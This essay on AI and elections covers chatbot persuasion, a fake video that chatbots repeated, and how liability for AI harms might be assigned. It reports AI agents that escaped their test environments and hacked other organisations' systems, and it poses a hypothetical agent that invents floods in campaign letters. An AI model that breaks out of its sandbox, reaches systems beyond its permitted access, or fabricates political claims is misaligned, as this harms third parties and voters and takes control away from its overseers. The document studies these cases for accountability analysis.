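Suppose the campaign group gets 1 per cent of the town's 10,000 voters to talk to its chatbot. Each of them becomes 4 points more favourable to the barrier on a scale from 0 to 100, and a third of that change lasts until polling day. The average opinion in the town then shifts by

0.01 × 4 × ⅓ ≈ 0.013 points.

If a 4-point shift on an opinion scale meant that the chatbot initially won over four of every 100 people it reached, it would keep one or two of those voters. That assumption is generous, because people's opinions can shift without changing their votes.

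Because the three numbers are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the result. They differ in how much they could plausibly grow:

| Assumption changed | Average shift in the town |
|---|---|
| None | 0.013 points |
| The conversation takes place on the eve of the vote, so none of the effect fades | 0.040 |
| The chatbot moves people by 13 points, as in the British experiments | 0.043 |
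| The chatbot reaches half the voters | 0.67 |

Reach matters most because it could grow fiftyfold, while the lasting share can only triple and the size of the effect, on present evidence, can't grow much more than that. A campaign is unlikely to get half a town to text with its chatbot, but half a town might well ask ChatGPT or Gemini about the barrier on their own. If that chatbot's answers slightly favoured the barrier and moved people by only 1 point, the average shift would be about 0.17 points, more than 12 times the original figure. The campaign against the barrier could answer a rival's chatbot with its own, but it would have no obvious way to offset a slant in a chatbot that half the town uses.

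Small shifts occasionally decide elections. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million, a margin of 0.009 per cent. A campaign chatbot could therefore decide an election, though the calculation shows that it would decide very few.

### The fake video of James Talarico

False claims can also reach voters through the AI tools they already use. On 20 October 2026, a day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before the social network X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers traced the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for videos of fake whistleblowers.

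By the next morning, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation to people who asked about it. Google's AI Overview, the summary shown with search results, also repeated it, citing sources that didn't mention it. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's analysis, attributes this to a "data void", a gap that opens when a claim is so new that reliable sources haven't yet covered it. Marchal and colleagues had warned of this kind of feedback loop between social media and AI systems.

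Storm-1516 manipulated its audience on any of the accounts. It hid its identity, exploited people's sympathy for whistleblowers and had no interest in whether they had good reasons. Google's and Microsoft's tools had no apparent aim of influencing the election, so they weren't manipulators even on Klenk's undemanding account. But they misinformed people, and presenting the accusation as an answer gave it authority. A resident who sees an anonymous video may wonder who made it and why, but she has less reason to be suspicious when the same claim comes from a tool she asked for information.

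Talarico won the election, but that doesn't prove the video had no effect, since nobody knows how many voters changed their minds after seeing it or the chatbots' answers. An earlier wave of such operations found hardly any audience. Tadepalli points out that none of the five in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of impact. By comparison, 850,000 views in a day is a striking number, although viewing something doesn't mean changing one's vote.

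### Whose purposes the systems served

In text conversations people have agreed to, AI now changes minds more effectively than the best human persuaders researchers have tested against it. Nobody has shown that AI has changed an election result. There is no evidence in any known case that an AI system pursued a political aim of its own.

In the experiments, the researchers decided what the chatbots argued for, so chatbots in the same study could support Harris with some voters and Trump with others. In Wisconsin, the virtual assistant served Defend Our Courts and used only that group's information. A voter who asked it about Taylor's opponent was in effect asking people who wanted that candidate to lose. But the assistant introduced itself as a virtual assistant and invited questions about Taylor's record, so voters had a fair idea of what they were dealing with.

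Campaigns also use chatbots to make voters feel heard and to collect data about them, which voters may overlook. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, said he was "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to help people feel that someone was listening to them. NPR describes chatbots that record what each voter wants so that campaigns can use it in later messages. If the tenant told the barrier campaign's chatbot that she worried about her rent, the campaign wouldn't need to buy that information.

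The video of Talarico served Russian aims, whether or not Storm-1516 expected chatbots to repeat its false claim. Google and Microsoft had nothing obvious to gain from the claim, but their products helped spread it.

Developers could also influence campaigns in which they take no side. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides in a campaign depend on the same few models, whoever decides which positions those models will argue for gains power over both. In the river town, the farmer's supporters would be at a disadvantage if the best available chatbot readily argued for the barrier but produced only weak arguments against it.

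Such a disadvantage can arise without anyone choosing it. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, in all three countries and with every model tested. The researchers had told the chatbots to be truthful, according to Nature Asia. The false claims didn't make the chatbots more or less effective, but voters who talked to chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates got less accurate information.

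## Who answers when an AI system causes political harm?

AI can mislead voters without anyone having planned it, which makes it hard to say who should answer for the result. Answering for a harm can mean paying for it, explaining it or losing office over it, and these can fall to different people. Suppose the floods invented by the letter-writing AI agent change the result of the vote on the barrier. The campaign group might have to pay, perhaps only the software firm's engineers could explain what happened, and residents could vote out only the councillors, who never saw the letters. Calling the system an agent may change who answers in one of these ways without changing who answers in the others.

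### Control and knowledge

People usually blame someone for an outcome only if that person had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what might happen. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn can prevent both conditions from being met. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine can be held responsible for what it does because they can predict and control it. A learning machine changes with experience, so its maker or operator may be unable, even in principle, to predict its behaviour. Matthias concluded that they cannot then be responsible for it, and that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

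The invented floods seem to fit. The campaign group had no control over letters it never read, and if the AI agent had written accurate ones for months, perhaps nobody expected it to start making things up. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* names Robert Sparrow as the other main defender of this view. In a 2007 passage on autonomous weapons, which List quotes, Sparrow argues that nobody can punish the weapon, and that an officer who answers for everything it does will sometimes answer for actions he could not control.

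Some harms, such as a hurricane's damage, leave no responsibility gap even though nobody is to blame, because nobody thinks anyone should answer for them. List adapts a definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, on which a gap exists if something with only minimal agency did the harm, no one else is fully responsible for it, and a normal human being who had done the same thing would have been. On this definition, whether there is a gap depends partly on what the AI system is. If a system that writes false letters is like a hurricane, the letters are an accident or somebody's negligence, and there is no gap. If it is an agent that can't bear blame, some of the responsibility that a human writer would have borne falls on nobody.

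### Replies to Matthias

One reply is to trace responsibility to an earlier decision. A drunk driver can't predict whom she will hit and has poor control of the car, but she had knowledge and control when she picked up the keys. The campaign group likewise chose to send 4,000 letters without reading them. List also rejects the idea that unpredictability alone excuses makers and operators. A group that knows it can't predict what its AI agent will write has a reason to read the letters before sending them.

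This reply works only to the extent that using the AI agent was careless. If the group tested it for a month and read every tenth letter, and it still invented the floods, there may be no earlier mistake to find. But once newspapers have reported one case of invented floods, the next campaign group can't say that nobody could have known. The kind of gap Matthias described therefore tends to close as a harm becomes familiar, and to reopen when a new kind of harm appears.

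Another reply divides responsibility among several people. List thinks people can answer for what an AI system does if they knowingly carried it out as operators, authorised it as owners or regulators, or designed the system. In the river town, the campaign group authorised what the system did and the software firm designed the system, but there was no knowing operator. The group's and the firm's combined responsibility may still be too small for the harm. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people, an inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. Theorists of group agency would have closed that gap by holding the company itself responsible, but this requires an agent that can bear responsibility.

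Compensating the victim is simpler, because courts in many countries let a victim recover the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers, who then argue among themselves about their shares. This doesn't settle how much blame each deserves, but the victim doesn't have to wait until they agree.

Strict liability goes further and makes someone pay even if nobody was at fault. List suggests it for AI systems that can't be responsible themselves, as in the food industry. For example, suppose a vote won by false letters would cost 4,000 households $90 each, or $360,000, and the AI agent has a 1 in 200 chance of causing this. The expected loss is $1,800. A fact-checking step costs $1,000 and cuts the chance to 1 in 1,000, which lowers the expected loss to $360.

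The check saves more than it costs, so a court would probably find a group negligent for omitting it. A group that fears a negligence claim has reason to buy the check, but residents bear the loss if the floods appear anyway. Under strict liability, the group bears that loss, which raises its expected cost of using the AI agent from $1,000 to $1,360. If the agent saves $1,200 before these costs compared with paying a student to write the letters, the group will use the agent under a negligence rule but hire the student under strict liability.

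The calculation requires putting a price on the harm, which is much harder for political harms than for spoiled food. The tax is easy to count, but nobody knows what a fair vote is worth to a farmer who lost it, and strict liability can't give him one.

### The New Hampshire robocall

Some political harms involve AI but leave no doubt about who directed them. Two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state party. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the calls, and a magician in New Orleans had made the recording for $150 with voice-cloning software. Kramer admitted commissioning them and said he wanted to warn people about AI.

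The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, fined Kramer $6 million for faking the caller ID. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the national party had refused to recognise it, and in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of every charge. The League of Women Voters and several voters also sued him and the companies involved.

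Kramer had all the control and knowledge that blame requires. The software chose neither the message nor the voters, so calling it an agent would have been false and would have changed nothing. If the acquittal was too lenient, the fault lies with the election law or the jury, since a man who hired a human impressionist could have used the same defence. The fine was for faking the caller's number, which Kramer could have done without AI.

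Nobody could vote Kramer out, because he held no office. He had worked for a rival candidate, Dean Phillips, whose campaign said it had known nothing about the calls. Voters could at most have blamed Phillips for his choice of consultant.

### The chatbot that misdescribed a refund

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. According to another page on the site, the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused his claim, and he took it to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes.

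In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its representatives, including a chatbot, told customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars, including about 651 in damages.

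Rivers didn't have to decide whether the chatbot was an agent. If an employee had given Moffatt the same advice by telephone, the airline would normally have had to pay as well, under vicarious liability. Air Canada's argument could have succeeded only if the chatbot had been something like an independent business, with its own name and money, and nobody had set it up that way.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and "part of the website" is a narrow ground for liability. It covers a council chatbot that gives residents the wrong polling date. It fits less well if the campaign group's AI agent runs on another company's computers and writes to people who never visited any website, though the group could still be vicariously liable.

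Moffatt could show what the chatbot's mistake had cost him, but the political harm caused by the council's chatbot has no market price. A resident who turns up a day late has lost a vote, and she may care more about why it happened and whether the council will fix it than about compensation. Air Canada paid Moffatt without telling the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. A council that did the same would compensate the resident without explaining the error. Council members can lose their seats, so they have a stronger motive than an airline to describe the chatbot as something that acted alone.

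### AI agents that nobody directed

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. Nobody is known to have told them to. They did not attack an election, but an AI agent that broke into a voter register the night before one would raise the same questions about who answers for it.

On 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, against developers of general-purpose models. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. On 1 September, the Commission said it had sent questions to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI,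 Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacks because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The European Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies. If it finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

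Here the companies have to explain their systems' behavior, whatever those systems are called. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web points out that companies can be punished just for refusing a request for information or giving a misleading answer. If the answers aren't enough, the Commission's AI Office can test a model directly and ask for its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That matters for AI agents because their developers may not know why an agent did something until they have studied the records.

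Who pays for the harm is less settled. A fine punishes the company but doesn't compensate the organisations that its AI agents hacked. The Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who sees a case for proposing a directive again. European voters can't remove the head of an AI company from office, but they elect the Parliament, which can dismiss the Commission. They can therefore hold the regulator to account more easily than the companies it regulates.

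### More than a tool, less than a culprit

If AI is only a tool, the people responsible for the harm it causes are those who used it badly or made it badly. Nobody used these AI agents to hack anyone. The companies could still be liable for making or testing them badly, which is a sensible view of liability but does little to explain what happened. An engineer examining a burst drill looks for a crack in the metal, but an investigator of these hacks also has to ask what the AI agents were trying to achieve and what information they had about their situation.

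The legal dispute in Europe raises another problem for the tool view. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have disputed whether the AI Act, which exempts research, covers these incidents at all. Bloomberg's sources thought the hacks might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. An exemption for research makes sense for most software, because a program on a developer's own computers rarely hurts anyone else until somebody uses it, but an AI agent can get out of those computers by itself. Agency isn't the only reason to regulate research, since a laboratory virus can also escape and isn't an agent in anything like the same sense. But agency does make it riskier to assume that harm begins when a product goes on sale.

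Criminal law may leave a real gap. A person who had done what these AI agents did could go to prison. But computer crime laws typically require someone to have gained access knowingly or intentionally, so if nobody at the companies intended it, perhaps no one is guilty of that crime, and a court can't imprison software. This comes closer to Himmelreich's definition than the New Hampshire or Air Canada cases do, at least if the companies took proper care. If they didn't, the gap is smaller.

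We can hold the companies liable without either blaming the AI agents or calling them tools, even if the agents pursued goals they worked out themselves. In many legal systems, a person who keeps a tiger must pay for the harm it does if it escapes, however good the cage was. The keeper is liable even though the tiger acts for itself, and the tiger is not treated as legally responsible.

### List's licence

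Under List's rule for high-stakes settings, either an autonomous AI system must itself be morally responsible or a legal representative must take on the liability. The rule would work like an operating licence, with money or insurance required to cover that liability. It is meant to stop people from escaping the consequences of a risky decision by claiming that "the algorithm did it". List also supports Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal for an "ethical black box", a recorder like the one in an aircraft, which would let investigators reconstruct how a system reached its decision.

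Under this rule, only *moral* agency could remove the need for a person or company to take over a system's liability. Calling the system an agent isn't enough, since the tiger is an agent too. If a future system had moral agency, its developer would benefit considerably from having that certified, so the certifier would need to be hard to persuade. A cautious government could require a person or company to take over the liability in every case.

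List's examples of high-stakes settings are transport, medicine, finance and war. A campaign letter seems harmless compared with a military drone, and a government that licensed every AI agent that mentioned an election would gain a dangerous power over political speech. For politics, recorders and insurance seem more useful than licences.

### Personhood as a bundle

Joel Leibo and three colleagues think that asking what an AI system really is will not settle such questions. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, they treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society gives to something because doing so is useful. A society could give these separately, for example by letting people sue an AI agent without granting it a vote or a claim to welfare, which they call "sanctionability without suffrage".

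Leibo and colleagues propose borrowing from maritime law to deal with an AI agent whose owner has died or can't be found. A ship's owner may live abroad or hide behind a chain of companies, so maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself and sell it if the owner doesn't come forward to pay. Similarly, a court could seize the money the AI agent uses to operate, or order that its software stop running.

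Even when there is an owner, they worry that he will take the profits and then argue that he could not foresee the decision that did the damage. They suggest adapting the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave to do business with, by requiring an AI agent to have a fund or insurance before it could operate. But the *peculium* also capped what the owner had to pay, so a fund set up to help victims could also protect the owner from them. If the campaign group's AI agent had a fund of $50,000 and caused a loss of $360,000, residents would go without the other $310,000 unless the law let them pursue the owner for it.

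An AI agent is also easier to replace than a ship. Leibo and colleagues point out that it could copy itself and get new credentials to escape a penalty, and they discuss registers and permanent identities to prevent this. The purposes they list for a penalty include deterrence, satisfying people's sense of justice, removing a faulty system and correcting its behaviour. Deterrence depends on how the AI agent works, because the agent must adjust its conduct to avoid losses. A court can switch off a faulty agent even if it doesn't adjust its conduct.

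### Rajagopalan's chain back to a human

Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood for AI is neither necessary nor sufficient, according to the abstract of a 2026 article that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. For two thousand years, the law has given personality to things that aren't human, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. In each case, this worked through human officeholders whom a court could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have nobody in that position. If a court simply declared the agent a person, the case would have a named defendant but no representative, no assets and no way to stop the conduct.

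Rajagopalan sorts deployments into those where one firm builds and runs the AI agent, those where the developer and deployer are different but known, and those where neither can be identified. She tests the law of representatives, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability. All five doctrines fail at some point in the last group because nobody can be held responsible. The 2026 hacks belong in the first group and the river town's letters in the second, so the cases known so far fall outside the group that is hardest for liability law.

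Rajagopalan's solution borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and lorries. It requires registration, identification, verification, proof of ability to pay, a traceable history and a power to suspend the activity. Leibo and colleagues propose much of the same, although they defend personhood and she rejects it. They expect the search for a responsible human to fail often and want a defendant for those cases, while Rajagopalan wants rules that make sure the search succeeds. Her approach is safer for elections, because a foreign operation that hides its identity would be happy to have an AI agent sued in its place. But such an operation wouldn't register either, and then any scheme could do little more than help the authorities shut the system down.

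### The draft SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the US House of Representatives, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan has separately proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

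The SAFE draft directly covers the undirected cases. It assumes that a model can take an action nobody intended, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is only a tool, and it would still hold the developer responsible. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external use, so the dispute about research in Europe would matter less in the United States. But the draft is not yet law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

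The advantage of making the developer pay is that a developer can change a model for everyone who uses it. But in the river town, the action was partly intended, because the campaign group told the AI agent to win the vote, though it did not tell it to lie. If the developer pays for everything the group didn't literally ask for, the group has less reason to read the agent's letters. But the law will do little if the developer can escape liability by pointing to the group's instruction. Courts would have to decide whose intention counts and how specific it has to be.

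### The invented floods again

The proposals would send the residents to different people:

| Proposal | Who pays | Who must explain | Does agency matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List's licence | The AI agent's legal representative | The representative, with the recorder's data | Only if the AI agent is a moral agent |
| Leibo and colleagues' bundle | The owner, or the AI agent's fund if no owner can be found | The owner, or whoever registered the AI agent | Only for choosing penalties that would change its behaviour |
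| Rajagopalan's register | The registered person or firm, or its insurer | The same person or firm | No |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Probably the LLM's developer | The developer | Only in that the model must have done something unintended |

Residents can't vote out a campaign group, a developer or an AI system. The group can go bankrupt and the developer can lose a lawsuit without voters having any say. This is the biggest difference between political accountability and business liability. Calling the AI system an agent is least useful here, because residents can't vote it out whether or not it counts as one.

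Voters could remove officials who had a decision to make. If the council required campaigns to register their AI agents and then ignored a complaint about the floods, its members would have to defend that at the next election. The SAFE draft would have the same effect on a larger scale by letting the US Commerce Secretary block a dangerous model. Voters don't elect the Secretary, but they elect the president who appoints one, and a president whose government approved a model would find it harder to blame the model for the harm it caused.
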